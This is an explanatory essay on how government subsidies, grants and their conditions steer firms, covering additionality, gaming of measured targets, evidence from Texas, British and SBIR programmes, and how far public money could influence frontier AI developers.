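# Subsidies and grants as tools for steering firms toward public goals, and how well they fit frontier AI

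## Subsidies, grants and the conditions attached to them

A subsidy is support that a government gives to a firm or other body on terms the market would not offer. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, the treaty that limits members' subsidies, defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that leaves the recipient better off. Financial contributions include grants, loans, share purchases, loan guarantees, taxes that the state chooses not to collect, and goods or services that it provides, other than general infrastructure. A grant is a subsidy that the recipient does not have to repay as long as it keeps to the terms.

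A subsidy regime is a standing set of rules under which a government gives firms financial support in return for stated behaviour. Business subsidies in upper-middle-income countries average 4.2% of GDP, the highest on record, according to Venugopalan's review of the World Bank's 2026 report on industrial policy (government efforts to steer what an economy produces).

Most of what economists know about these regimes comes from steel mills, shipyards and factories in poor regions. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are newer candidates for subsidies. They train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through it while adjusting the numbers inside it. Both training models and using them to answer users require compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised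 chips in data centres. The most advanced chips are scarce, and the developers' private spending is far larger than most public grants.

### The instruments

Governments have five main ways to deliver support. They differ in when the money moves and in who loses if the project fails.

| Instrument | When the money moves | Who bears the loss if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | At the start, in instalments, or after a result | The government loses what it has paid out; the firm loses its own share of the cost |
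| Tax credit | After the firm has spent its own money, usually when it files its tax return | Mostly the firm, which paid first; the government loses the credit already claimed |
| Cheap loan | At the start; the firm repays over years | The firm while it can repay, the government if it defaults |
| Equity purchase (the state buys shares) | At the start; money returns through dividends or a sale | Both, in proportion to their holdings, and they share gains the same way |
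| In-kind grant (land, electricity, computing time) | The government pays for the good or already owns it; no cash reaches the firm | The government bears the cost of the good, the firm whatever it added |

A compute voucher, a credit that pays part of the cost of renting compute, sits between a cash grant and an in-kind one.

Real schemes often combine instruments. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) describes how KfW, Germany's public development bank, financed energy-efficient buildings. KfW lent at 0.75% a year when the long-term rate was 2.68%, and it wrote off up to 25% of the loan on a new building after experts had certified the result. On a €100,000 loan, the borrower saved about €1,900 in interest in the first year and could have up to €25,000 of debt written off after certification. The borrower therefore had cash early but received most of the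 subsidy only if the building met the standard.

Israel's state venture capital company, Yozma, bought shares in start-ups instead of giving them grants. From 1993 it put in up to 40% of the money a qualifying start-up raised, to a limit of $8 million, and let the firms buy out the state's stake within seven years at the original value plus interest. The buyout right made the offer attractive, but the state still bore its full share of the losses when start-ups failed and could earn little more than interest when they succeeded.

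### Who pays and who receives

Central government sets the aim and the budget. A paying agency, which may be a ministry department, a public bank or a separate public body, chooses among applicants, writes the agreements, checks results and releases the money. The firm does the work and knows its own costs and plans far better than the agency does. Some local governments offer firms land or grants of their own, and some receive money from central government with conditions attached.

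These parties can want different things. Italy's Law 488/92 gave nearly €26 billion to investment projects between 1996 and 2007. The ministry ranked applicants partly on objective measures, such as the number of jobs they promised, while local politicians scored them on innovation and environmental effect. Mazzucato and Rodrik cite a 2022 study by Cingano and colleagues, who found political bias in the choice of recipients and concluded that relying more on the objective measures could cut costs substantially.

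Even without political pressure, a funding agency has to stay close enough to firms to learn what is feasible, yet independent enough to stop funding them when they fail. Without that independence, it ends up serving the firms it funds. The sociologist Peter Evans called the combination of close contact and independence "embedded autonomy".

### Why pay, when a government could order or tax

In simple cases, an order backed by a fine costs the government less than a subsidy. The legal scholars De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013), start from a setting where everyone faces similar costs, the lawmaker knows those costs, and the law requires the same of everyone. A high enough penalty then makes everyone comply, so nobody ever pays it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, point out that a threat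 can be reused after people comply, whereas each act of compliance uses up a reward. Suppose a government wants ten firms each to take a step that costs €1 million. It must pay them at least €10 million, and pay it again the next year if the step recurs. A credible fine of slightly more than €1 million would cost the government almost nothing, because every firm would comply.

They argue that payment works better than punishment in two situations. The first is when the lawmaker does not know what to ask of whom. A ministry that wants a new industrial process cannot tell which firm is able to develop it, so a fine for failing would fall on firms that never could have succeeded. The second is when the lawmaker needs much more from some parties than from others. If one company must build an unprofitable plant to help a poor region, a penalty makes that company poorer while its rivals are unaffected,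 but a payment compensates it. Both situations are common in industrial policy. However, the argument assumes that the lawmaker chooses the cheapest tool for the public. Firms lobby much harder for subsidies than for fines, so a government's decision to pay is weak evidence that paying was the right choice.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also note that when nobody checks whether a party complied, it gets no reward, just as if it had violated the rule, whereas under a fine it pays nothing, just as if it had complied. A grant paid up front loses this advantage of a reward, because the firm already holds the money and the agency has to discover the breach and recover the sum.

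A more serious limit is that funding conditions bind only those who accept the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*, the US Supreme Court likens federal funding terms to a contract that the applicant must accept "knowingly and voluntarily", so the government has to state the terms clearly beforehand, and they have to relate to the purpose of the programme. If a firm declines a grant, the agency cannot use the grant's terms to inspect or fine it. The government then has to use the law or make a better offer to get what it wants from that firm.

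### Four questions to ask of a condition

Conditionality means the obligations a recipient accepts in exchange for support. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2026), in *Industrial policy with conditionalities*, use the word more narrowly. For them, an export subsidy that raises exports involves no conditionality, since the money rewards exporting directly. Conditionality begins when the government also asks for something the firm would normally count as a cost, such as training or cleaner production. This distinction is hard to maintain even in their own cases, since KfW's debt relief pays directly for the energy standard it requires. The broader sense is more convenient because it covers both the export targets that South Korea attached to cheap credit in the 1960s and the limits on share buybacks in the US CHIPS Act of 2022.

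Their taxonomy sorts conditions along four dimensions, the most obvious being the behaviour the government wants from the firm. Under this dimension they list access to the resulting product at a fair price, direction of the firm's work toward a social goal, sharing of profits, and reinvestment. The British government's deal over the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine is an example of an access condition. In return for public money and an advance order, the partners agreed to supply the vaccine without profit during the pandemic.

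Terms can be fixed for everyone or open to negotiation. In ScotWind, Scotland's leasing round for offshore wind, each developer wrote its own statement of what it would spend on suppliers and where. The figures did not affect how bids were scored, but the lease made them binding. A developer could revise them with the consent of Crown Estate Scotland, the public body that manages the seabed. A developer that spent less than 25% of its final commitment would forfeit the final lease. Letting firms write their own commitments draws on what they know, but it also encourages them to promise little.

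The third dimension is how the government and the firm split risk and reward. Israel's innovation agency has paid up to half of a research project's budget. The firm repays the grant with interest through royalties, which start at 3% of sales, and owes nothing if the project earns nothing. In the working paper, Mazzucato and Rodrik call explicit sharing of rewards "rather rare".

The last consideration is measurement, which covers whether the condition has a checkable criterion and who checks it. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, set a cost target of $100 per kilowatt-hour for its energy storage programme. Its programme directors review each project against technical and commercial milestones, and a project that misses them can lose its funding.

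The taxonomy describes conditions but does not rank them. Mazzucato and Rodrik say they are not trying to establish causal effects, and they did not pick their cases at random. Venugopalan infers from the cases that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced. That is plausible, but a handful of chosen examples cannot establish it.

### What conditions cost

Without definite conditions, a government has no grounds to complain if a firm takes the subsidy and carries on as before, and politically connected firms will be first in line for the money. Mazzucato and Rodrik say conditions turn a handout into a deal, but they add that a "shopping list" of requirements can stifle innovation.

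Schmitz, in *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, puts more weight on that second point. His evidence is the European Union's scheme for Important Projects of Common European Interest, which lets member states give large projects in fields such as batteries and microelectronics subsidies that EU competition rules would otherwise block. The scheme has allocated over €37 billion since 2018. Applicants must prove that they need the aid and, often, that their project goes beyond the global state of the art. Approval has routinely taken four to five years, and 14 of the 27 member states have never taken part. Schmitz concludes that the procedure selects for skill with paperwork. Small budgets and small industrial sectors probably also explain why some states have not taken part, but the delay alone is a serious problem in a field where technology changes faster than projects are approved.

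A demanding condition can also defeat its own purpose. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has strategic reasons to keep its most advanced production at home, so requiring a European plant to surpass the world's best excludes a firm that Europe would most like to attract. Germany responded to approval delays by letting firms start building at their own risk before the aid was approved, but a firm that does so will find it harder to prove that it needed the aid.

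Reid, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, describes a trade-off between ambition and participation. Too few firms apply if the conditions are too demanding, but the money achieves nothing if they are too lax. One response is to offer firms a menu of conditions. Morocco's 2022 investment charter, for example, asks an investor either to put in about $5.5 million and create 50 permanent jobs, or to invest less and create 150 jobs. Menus give the agency more to check, and Reid concedes that there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

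These burdens most deter firms with other sources of money. A company that can raise the same sum from investors in a few weeks will not spend four years on paperwork for a grant, though a struggling manufacturer with no alternative might.

### One grant from application to final report

An invented example shows how the remaining terms fit together. A ministry wants factory jobs in a poor region, and its agency offers to cover 20% of the cost of new plant and machinery. A water pump maker applies for €2 million toward a €10 million production line and promises 100 new jobs by the end of the third year.

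The firm states on the form that it would build nothing without the grant, but its board has already approved a smaller line that would take €6 million of investment and create 60 jobs. Additionality is the part of the supported activity that would not have happened without the support, which here means €4 million of investment and 40 jobs. The agency believes it is paying €20,000 per job. It is actually paying €50,000 per additional job, but it can't work this out because nobody outside the firm can see the plan for the smaller line.

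The agency pays €400,000 when the agreement is signed. It pays another €800,000 once an inspector has seen the machines in place. This is a milestone payment, which the agency releases only after verifying a specified result. The firm gets the last €800,000 only if its payroll shows 100 new workers on 31 December of the third year. With 99, it gets none of that instalment. Such a threshold, where a tiny change in the measured quantity greatly changes the payment, is called a notch. A clawback clause lets the agency recover the whole grant if the plant closes within five years.

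By that December the firm has hired 88 people. Compliance means achieving what the condition was meant to achieve, in this case 100 lasting jobs. The firm instead hires twelve more people on six-week contracts and collects its €800,000. This is gaming, because the firm has met the measured requirement without delivering the goal behind it. Every number in its final report is accurate. Of the 88 lasting jobs, 60 would have existed anyway, so the ministry has bought 28 additional jobs at about €71,000 each.

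Some of the benefit may have gone to the firm's supplier. If the company that sold it the machines knew about the grant and charged €500,000 extra, that supplier received a quarter of the public money. Economists call the division of a subsidy's benefit between buyer and supplier its incidence. If sales collapse in the fourth year, the firm can also tell the ministry that enforcing the clawback would eliminate 88 jobs in the region. A firm that expects the ministry to give way has a soft budget constraint, and the clause will have had little effect on its behavior from the day it signed.

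A firm can also comply with a subsidy's terms without the subsidy adding anything. An honest firm that had always meant to build the full line would keep every term and create its 100 jobs, but it would have created them anyway. Mazzucato and Rodrik distinguish whether the firm did something it would not otherwise have done from the "much tougher" question of whether the result was worth the public cost. Twenty-eight additional jobs at €71,000 each could still be a fair price in a region where long-term unemployment costs the state more than that, but to judge this the agency would have to know that 28 of the jobs were additional.

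## How much a subsidy changes what a firm does

An agency cannot observe what a single firm would have done without a subsidy. The agency that funded the pump maker, for example, could not see that the firm would have built a smaller factory without the grant. But economists can estimate how often a subsidy changes the decision across many firms, and they usually find that it seldom does for large companies.

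### Which payments change a decision

A firm goes ahead with a project if R, the present value of what it expects to get back, is at least the project's cost, C. If the government pays a subsidy S on condition that the project happens, the firm goes ahead if R + S ≥ C.

Suppose the project costs $100 million and the grant is $10 million. A firm that expects to earn $105 million builds with or without the grant, and keeps the $10 million as extra profit. A firm that expects $93 million builds only because the grant lifts its total to $103 million. A firm that expects $80 million doesn't build even with the grant on offer, so it never collects the money. The grant therefore changes the behaviour only of firms that expect to earn at least $90 million but less than $100 million.

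The agency cannot tell the first two firms apart, so it pays both. If it makes N grants of size G, and a share *a* of the funded projects would not otherwise have happened, it spends N × G to induce *a* × N projects, or G divided by *a* for each one. For example, a hundred grants of $10 million cost $1 billion. If they induce 20 projects, each induced project costs $50 million. The other 80 grants transfer $800 million from taxpayers to the owners of firms that would have built anyway, and taxpayers get nothing in return.

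A larger grant moves more firms, but each additional project costs more. Suppose that raising the grant from $10 million to $15 million increases the number of induced projects from 20 to 30, while the same 80 firms would have built regardless. The total cost is now 110 × $15 million, or $1.65 billion. That is $650 million more than before, or $65 million for each of the ten extra projects, because the agency also pays another $5 million to every firm it was already funding. A cheaper way to lower the cost per induced project is to raise *a* by finding applicants who would not build without the grant.

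### How often an incentive tips a location decision

American states and cities offer firms tax breaks and grants to build there instead of elsewhere. Researchers have spent decades estimating the "but for" percentage, which is the share of subsidised firms that would have decided differently without the incentive. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them.

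The range is wide partly because many of the studies are biased, and Bartik sorted them by the likely direction of the bias. A firm that applies for a tax break is often about to expand anyway, so comparing recipients with other firms can overstate the incentive's effect. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary of the review, *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, most of the estimates are probably too high. The next table converts the percentages into costs, using the formula above and an incentive of $1 million per firm.

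| Share of firms tipped | What the share represents | Cost per firm tipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Bottom of Bartik's plausible range | $50 million |
| 3.4% | Median of studies with no obvious bias | about $29 million |
| 12.7% | Median of all the estimates | about $8 million |
| 23.5% | Median of studies that probably overestimate | about $4.3 million |
| 25% | Top of the plausible range | $4 million |

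These differences determine whether the policy is worth having. The Upjohn Institute reports that the average incentive package produces a small net benefit if incentives are responsible for 12.7% of the jobs at subsidised firms, and loses money if they are responsible for 3.4%. A government that credits its incentives with every job at those firms is assuming 100%.

A Texas programme allowed a more direct look at individual deals. Chapter 313 of the state's tax code, passed in 2001, let school districts cap the property value on which they taxed a large new investment. A company that built a $1 billion plant might pay the main school tax on $100 million of it for ten years. The break was the same whether the plant employed 50 people or 500. The state reimbursed the school district for most of the lost revenue, and the district could also ask the company for a "supplemental payment", in effect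 a share of the company's tax saving.

Jensen (2017), in *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations*, used these side payments to infer how credibly companies could threaten to build elsewhere. The law fixed the size of the tax break, and nearly every district hired experienced consultants, so that threat was a company's only real leverage. The more believable it was, the less of its tax saving the company would have to give up. Across 257 projects from 2002 to 2014, companies handed over an average of 31% of their tax benefit, though the share varied widely. Sweetwater Power gave up 5% on its first wind farm. When it wanted to extend the site into neighbouring districts, where the new turbines had to connect to the existing ones, it gave up 44% and then 62%.

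To check the measure, Jensen compared it with the opinions of insiders. A consultant who had negotiated more than half of the early agreements told a newspaper in 2007 that he could think of only four projects that had needed the incentive: those of Toyota, Samsung, Texas Instruments and the refiner Motiva. All four had paid between zero and 7%. Jensen then asked five people who knew the programme well to judge the projects, and again the ones they considered dependent on the tax break had paid less. Applying these relationships to all 257 projects, he estimated in most of his models that fewer than 15% came because of the programme. He put the revenue lost on the rest at $4.4 billion. His models' average probabilities of 10% to 13% imply that the programme attracted some 26 to 33 projects. For each of these, Texas gave up roughly $130 million to $170 million in revenue on projects that would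 have come anyway.

The statistics are fragile because the first version of the estimate depends on those four projects and some of the experts may have lobbied for or against the programme. But the companies' applications support the same conclusion without any modelling. Jensen read 86 early applications that the state had not published and found evidence in 29 of them that the company would very probably have invested in Texas anyway. JD Wind applied for the tax break three years after its wind farm was built, and the application was approved. Dow explained in a footnote that it had started building before the application forms existed.

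In these cases, officials could often see a firm's plans but approved the deal anyway, because the school district collected a payment and the state bore the cost. A rule against funding projects already under construction would have prevented some of the most obvious waste. The Texas Comptroller's *Report of the Texas Economic Development Act 2025* (2025) records that the programme expired at the end of 2022, although the reports for 2023 still counted 919 active agreements.

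Firms can also pretend to be considering another location. South Carolina raised its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after the company received a competing bid from Nebraska. Internal company documents showed that Nebraska was never a contender, according to a 2016 study by Patrick that Jensen cites.

A subsidy can bring a project to a state without adding anything for the country. More than 65% of applicants to Texas's Chapter 313 program justified their request by saying they could build elsewhere in the United States. If Texas attracts a plant that would otherwise have gone to Oklahoma, the additionality is 100% for Texas and zero for the nation.

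### Why small firms respond and large ones don't

National governments usually want firms to invest more in total, and the best evidence on whether subsidies achieve this comes from a British programme that subsidised investment to support jobs in struggling areas. Because areas qualify when they are doing badly, simply comparing eligible and ineligible places makes the subsidy look useless or harmful. *Some causal effects of an industrial policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using changes in the European rules that determine which areas may offer such aid. These changes made some places gain or lose eligibility for reasons unrelated to their own recent economic performance, and the paper measures how jobs responded to those shifts in eligibility alone.

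Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points, say from 20% to 30% of the cost of an investment, increased manufacturing employment by 10%. Unemployment also fell, which suggests that the areas gained jobs overall and workers didn't just move between employers. The whole effect came from small firms. Criscuolo and colleagues found that large companies accepted the subsidies without increasing their activity. Firms already operating in the areas invested and hired more but did not become more productive.

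The inequality R + S ≥ C doesn't depend on the size of the firm, so a $10 million grant should move a large firm with a project worth $93 million just as easily as a small one. Some other difference between large and small firms has to explain the result. One possibility is that a company considering fifty projects can submit the one it has already decided on, while a firm with a single project has nothing to substitute. A second explanation, with more evidence behind it, is that small firms also have to find the money for a project, even when it would be profitable.

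A start-up may have an idea that costs $1 million to develop and would return $1.5 million, which puts the project above the line. But investors cannot tell whether the technology works, and nobody will lend because the company has no buildings to offer as security. Economists call such a firm financially constrained. A $150,000 grant for a working prototype may convince an investor to fund the rest of the project. The rule that money paid to firms above the line changes nothing therefore holds only when the firm can finance the project without help, as a large company with cash in the bank usually can.

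Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, tested this on small energy companies. The US government's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme awards grants in two stages. Firms compete for a Phase 1 award of up to $150,000 (in 2013) to prove a concept over about nine months. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million to develop it over two years. They don't have to provide matching funds, and the government takes no shares.

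*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) uses applications from more than 4,500 firms between 1995 and 2013. Department of Energy officials ranked the applicants in each competition, typically about eleven, without knowing how many would get an award. The number of awards depended on budgets and averaged fewer than two. In a competition with two awards, the firm ranked second was therefore probably much like the firm ranked third, so Howell treated the difference in their later outcomes as the effect of the grant, a method called regression discontinuity design.

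The small grants had large effects. Phase 1 winners produced about 250% more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, than they would have without the award, and had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue. In an earlier draft of the work, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) found that an award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. These figures describe firms near the cut-off, and the top-ranked applicant in a competition may well have found private money anyway.

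The $1 million Phase 2 awards had no statistically significant effect on jobs, payroll, wages or revenue. They roughly doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, while the $150,000 Phase 1 awards raised them by 250% from an average of 12. Phase 2 therefore added about 20 per award and Phase 1 about 30, which means Phase 1 produced around ten times as many per dollar. Too few firms competed for Phase 2 to allow the same careful comparison, so Howell compared winners and losers directly. If the winners were better firms to begin with, that method overstates the grant's effect, which makes the weak result more convincing.

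Part of the reason is who applied. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never sought a Phase 2 award, and that firms with venture capital were especially likely not to apply. A Phase 2 applicant had to stick to its original business strategy and could not be more than half owned by investors. The larger grant therefore disproportionately attracted firms that had failed to raise money elsewhere. Texas had the opposite problem, with companies applying for help they didn't need.

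Several other findings fit the financing explanation. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found larger effects for more financially constrained firms, and judged it unlikely that awards worked mainly by signaling a firm's quality to investors. The effect on patents fell by about 20% with each previous award a firm had won. Among large firms that won often, grants seem to have replaced private investment. Small winners used some of the money to pay staff, particularly long-serving employees, as though those employees had been lending to the firm by accepting lower wages early on.

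European evidence suggests that this holds beyond American energy firms. *The causal effects of R&D grants* applied the same method to the European Union's SME Instrument, which copied SBIR, and found sizable effects on investment, employment and firms' chances of raising private equity. The benefits may also extend beyond the recipients. Cohen (2026), in *America's Seed Fund*, reads the evidence as showing that the Energy Department's awards stimulate complementary innovation at other firms, an effect that an estimate comparing only winning and losing applicants would miss.

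Giving grants to small firms does not guarantee a result, however. In its SBIR competitions, the US Air Force asked for narrowly specified products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. Howell and her colleagues found that winning one of these competitions had no measurable effect on patents, venture capital or military adoption. After 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose whatever they thought the Air Force needed, and winning one of those increased all three. The open competitions reached more young firms with no history of defence contracts, but they also worked better among firms that entered both kinds, so the freedom to choose the project mattered as well.

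Tax credits for angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies, worked much less well. In the US states that offered them, the number of angel investments rose by about 18%, but Howell and her co-authors found no increase in jobs or in the creation of high-tech firms. Some of the new angel investors were relatives and company insiders relabelling investments they would have made anyway. Professional investors barely reacted, and became less responsive as the potential for very large returns increased. On a $10 million investment, a 20% credit is worth $2 million. If the investor sees a 1% chance of a $2 billion payoff, revising that guess to 1.1% is worth just as much. Nobody can estimate such odds to a tenth of a percentage point, so the credit has little effect on the decision to invest.

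### Public money beside private AI spending

Frontier AI firms have all the features that made subsidies ineffective in these studies. They are large, they can raise private money, and their investors are betting on enormous payoffs.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count made after first-quarter earnings (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, July 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but data centres and chips for AI account for much of the growth.

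The leading independent developers have also become large businesses. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source (Reuters, August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, also according to unnamed sources (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Both figures are for revenue rather than profit, and they project recent sales over a full year, so neither company has yet taken in that much in twelve months.

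Public programmes for AI are far smaller than the four companies' spending. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing capacity, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025. At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend almost $2 billion a day. We can use that daily figure to compare these sums and two older programmes.

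| Public money | Amount | Time in which the four companies spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI computing plan, over five years | C$2 billion | Less than a day |
| SBIR awards by all US agencies, 2017 | about $2.5 billion | About 30 hours |
| European fund for large AI data centres | €20 billion | Less than two weeks |
| EU projects of common European interest in all fields, since 2018 | over €37 billion | About three weeks |

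The table compares budgets, but the inequality applies to one project at a time. If a company with $220 billion to spend is considering a $50 million project that would return only $45 million, a $5 million grant is enough to change its decision. A small grant can therefore influence a very large firm if it pays for something specific that the firm would almost have done anyway. Safety work might sometimes fit that description, but building more data centres and training larger models doesn't, because the developers are already doing both as fast as they can.

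### Whom a billion dollars could move

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on AI firms and gives it all to Amazon as a general investment subsidy. The grant would cover less than 0.5% of the company's $220 billion in planned capital spending for the year. Even if Amazon's investment rose by 1% for every 1% fall in its cost, the grant would add $1 billion of investment, too little to distinguish from an ordinary revision of the plan.

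Conditions attached to a grant reduce its value further. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion to $70 billion, a $1 billion grant equals five or six days of sales. Any condition that reduced a year's revenue by more than about 1.5%, for instance by delaying a product, would cost the company more than the grant was worth.

Howell's energy start-ups lacked money because investors could not judge their technology, and a first prototype removed that obstacle. A public grant removes no such obstacle for OpenAI. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described the company seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The leading developers are arguably short of money too, since a firm that keeps raising money presumably has uses for more. In that sense a grant might be fully additional, with every dollar going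 into extra computing capacity. But it would add about 3% to a funding round of that size and buy more of what investors were already paying for.

None of the four bodies of evidence deals with frontier AI developers. The large firms in the British study were manufacturers in struggling regions. Texas did subsidise very large companies, and Toyota and Samsung were among the four that the consultant thought had needed the tax break. But Jensen was asking whether they would have built in Texas without it, not whether they would have invested less overall. The mechanism still carries over, and in that respect AI developers look like a more extreme case of the large firms in the British study.

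Start-ups are different. Howell's Phase 1 awards cost $150,000 and raised the chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points. Dividing the award by that increase, as with the hundred grants above, gives about $1.7 million per additional firm that attracted investors. At that rate, $1 billion would produce 600 such firms. An AI start-up probably needs more than $150,000, since computing time is expensive. If the same nine-point increase took $5 million, each additional firm would cost about $56 million, and $1 billion would produce 18. The result depends on how small a grant can be and still let a company resolve investors' doubts about it. AI start-ups with famous founders don't need this help because they can raise money on their reputations, but an agency that picks the most impressive applications will tend to choose them.

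Universities differ even more from the leading developers. A research group cannot sell its discoveries as a company can, so R is low for the group itself, and it has no shareholders to make up the difference. A billion dollars would give 200 groups $5 million each, and most of the work they did with it would probably not have happened otherwise, unless universities or other funders cut their own contributions. Howell and another group of co-authors followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. Those researchers published less, particularly basic and widely cited work, and became about half as likely to found a high-tech company. They also became twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent. Private funders had partly replaced the government, but they wanted different things and kept more of the results to themselves. Public money therefore affects what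 kind of research universities do and who can use it, as well as how much they do.

Firms in smaller countries fall in between. A developer that spends $50 million a year on training models, in a country with few large investors, might triple its budget with a $100 million grant. The government could afford ten such grants, and each would very likely change what the recipient did. But Amazon plans to spend that much about every four hours in 2026. A grant can therefore go almost entirely to work the firm would not otherwise have done and still leave it far from the frontier. The agency should also check whether the firm belongs to a large conglomerate, because the parent might have paid for the work anyway.

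A smaller country can instead try to attract a leading developer's next data centre, which puts it in the position of Texas. The developer will build somewhere, and it knows much better than the government whether cheap electricity and available land have already determined the location. If a country offers $100 million per data centre and its offers change 12.7% of the decisions, the median of all the estimates Bartik reviewed, it pays nearly $800 million for each data centre that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

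## When firms comply and when they game the measure

Even if a grant is large enough to change a firm's plans, the firm can take the money and only pretend to do what it promised. Whether it does so depends mostly on how much complying would cost compared with pretending.

### When honesty pays better than faking

Let S be the subsidy and c the net cost of real compliance, which is what the firm spends on the required activity minus what the activity earns. Faking compliance costs g, for example the price of forging invoices. The agency detects a fake with probability p, and then takes back S and imposes a fine F.

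A firm that complies ends up with S − c. A firm that fakes pays g for certain, keeps S with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p. On average it ends up with (1 − p)S − pF − g, which is the same as S − p(S + F) − g. Both expressions begin with S, so it cancels when we compare them, and complying is at least as profitable as faking when

c ≤ p(S + F) + g.

The left side is what the firm saves by not complying, and the right side is the expected cost of faking. Take a subsidy of 100, a compliance cost of 60 and a faking cost of 5. A firm that complies makes 40, while one that fakes compliance and is never checked makes 95. If a firm caught faking must repay the subsidy and pay a fine of 50, the condition becomes 60 ≤ 150p + 5, so the agency has to catch at least 37% of fakes. If the firm only has to repay the subsidy, the agency has to catch at least 55%. The table gives the required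 detection rate for other fines, and for a programme in which faking costs 30 instead of 5.

| Fine | Detection rate needed if faking costs 5 | Detection rate needed if faking costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 30% |
| 50 | 37% | 20% |
| 100 | 28% | 15% |
| 200 | 18% | 10% |

Detecting fakes is expensive. An agency that inspects half its recipients has to recognise nearly three-quarters of the fakes it looks at to reach a 37% detection rate. Raising the fine is cheaper, since it only takes a line in the contract, but a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a company has spent the grant and has only 20 left, then even certain detection costs it just 20, plus the 5 it spent on faking, which is far less than the 60 it saved. For companies that expect to apply again, losing access to later subsidies works like a larger fine.

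The agency influences g, the cost of faking compliance, through its choice of what to measure, since a working factory is harder to fake than a sales document. It also influences c, the net cost of complying, because a more demanding condition costs more to meet and so makes faking more tempting. But c is zero or less for a firm that would have built without the subsidy, so a perfect compliance record may come mostly from such firms.

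A larger subsidy S gives a cheat more to lose, but it also attracts firms that could never comply at a profit. Suppose compliance would cost a weak firm 120, so that it either fakes compliance or stays out. With a fine of 50, it gains from faking as long as 100 − 150p − 5 is positive, which is true for any detection rate p below 63%. The 37% detection rate that keeps the capable firm honest is therefore too low to deter the weak firm. A generous scheme with easy entry needs much better inspection than the compliance condition alone suggests, or it needs to screen out such firms before they apply.

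All of this assumes that faking breaks a rule. The pump maker that hired twelve people on six-week contracts to reach 100 workers broke none, so p was zero and the inequality reduced to c ≤ g. Fines can't help in that case because there is no violation to punish, so the agency has to write a better condition.

### Strong pay for what the agency can measure

A firm can also neglect the goal without faking anything. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied someone who divides effort among several tasks when the person paying can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same effort, paying more for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest.

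An invented bus maker has ten engineers, who can work on range (how far a bus travels on one charge) or on reliability. On either task, the first engineer adds 10 to the firm's profits, the second adds 9, and so on. The firm does best by putting five on each. The government then introduces a subsidy for range that is worth 4 per engineer assigned to it. The firm moves two engineers to range, because the seventh there now adds 8 (4 from customers and 4 from the subsidy), the same as the third on reliability. If the subsidy is worth 10 per engineer, the firm puts all ten on range. The buses do travel further and every figure the firm reports is true, but nobody works on reliability.

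Holmström and Milgrom concluded that pay should depend less on the measured task than it would if that were the only task. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the best contract may pay a fixed sum. They also suggested grouping tasks so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. An agency could apply this by paying a factory per unit of output and funding a separate laboratory with a fixed grant. Tasks don't always compete, though. If work on range also makes the motor more reliable, paying for range improves both.

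A grant that paid an AI developer for its score on a particular safety test would give the developer less reason to work on dangers the test omits.

### A threshold and the firms just below it

When a subsidy jumps at a threshold, called a notch, the temptation to game the measure varies widely between companies. A company far below the threshold ignores it and one already above it has nothing more to gain, but a company just short of it can gain a large sum from a tiny change.

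China's InnoCom programme has a notch of this kind. It cuts income tax for certified high-tech companies that spend a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D). Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using confidential tax returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year between 2008 and 2011. Certified firms paid a 15% rate. Before 2008, other Chinese-owned firms paid 33%, and firms of every size had to spend at least 5% of sales on R&D to qualify. A 2008 reform lowered the standard rate to 25% and set different R&D thresholds for firms of different sizes.

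| Annual sales | R&D required after 2008 |
|---|---|
| Below 50 million yuan | 6% of sales |
| 50 million to 200 million yuan | 4% of sales |
| Above 200 million yuan | 3% of sales |

Applicants also had to pass an audit, employ enough graduates and research staff, and earn 60% of their sales from high-tech products.

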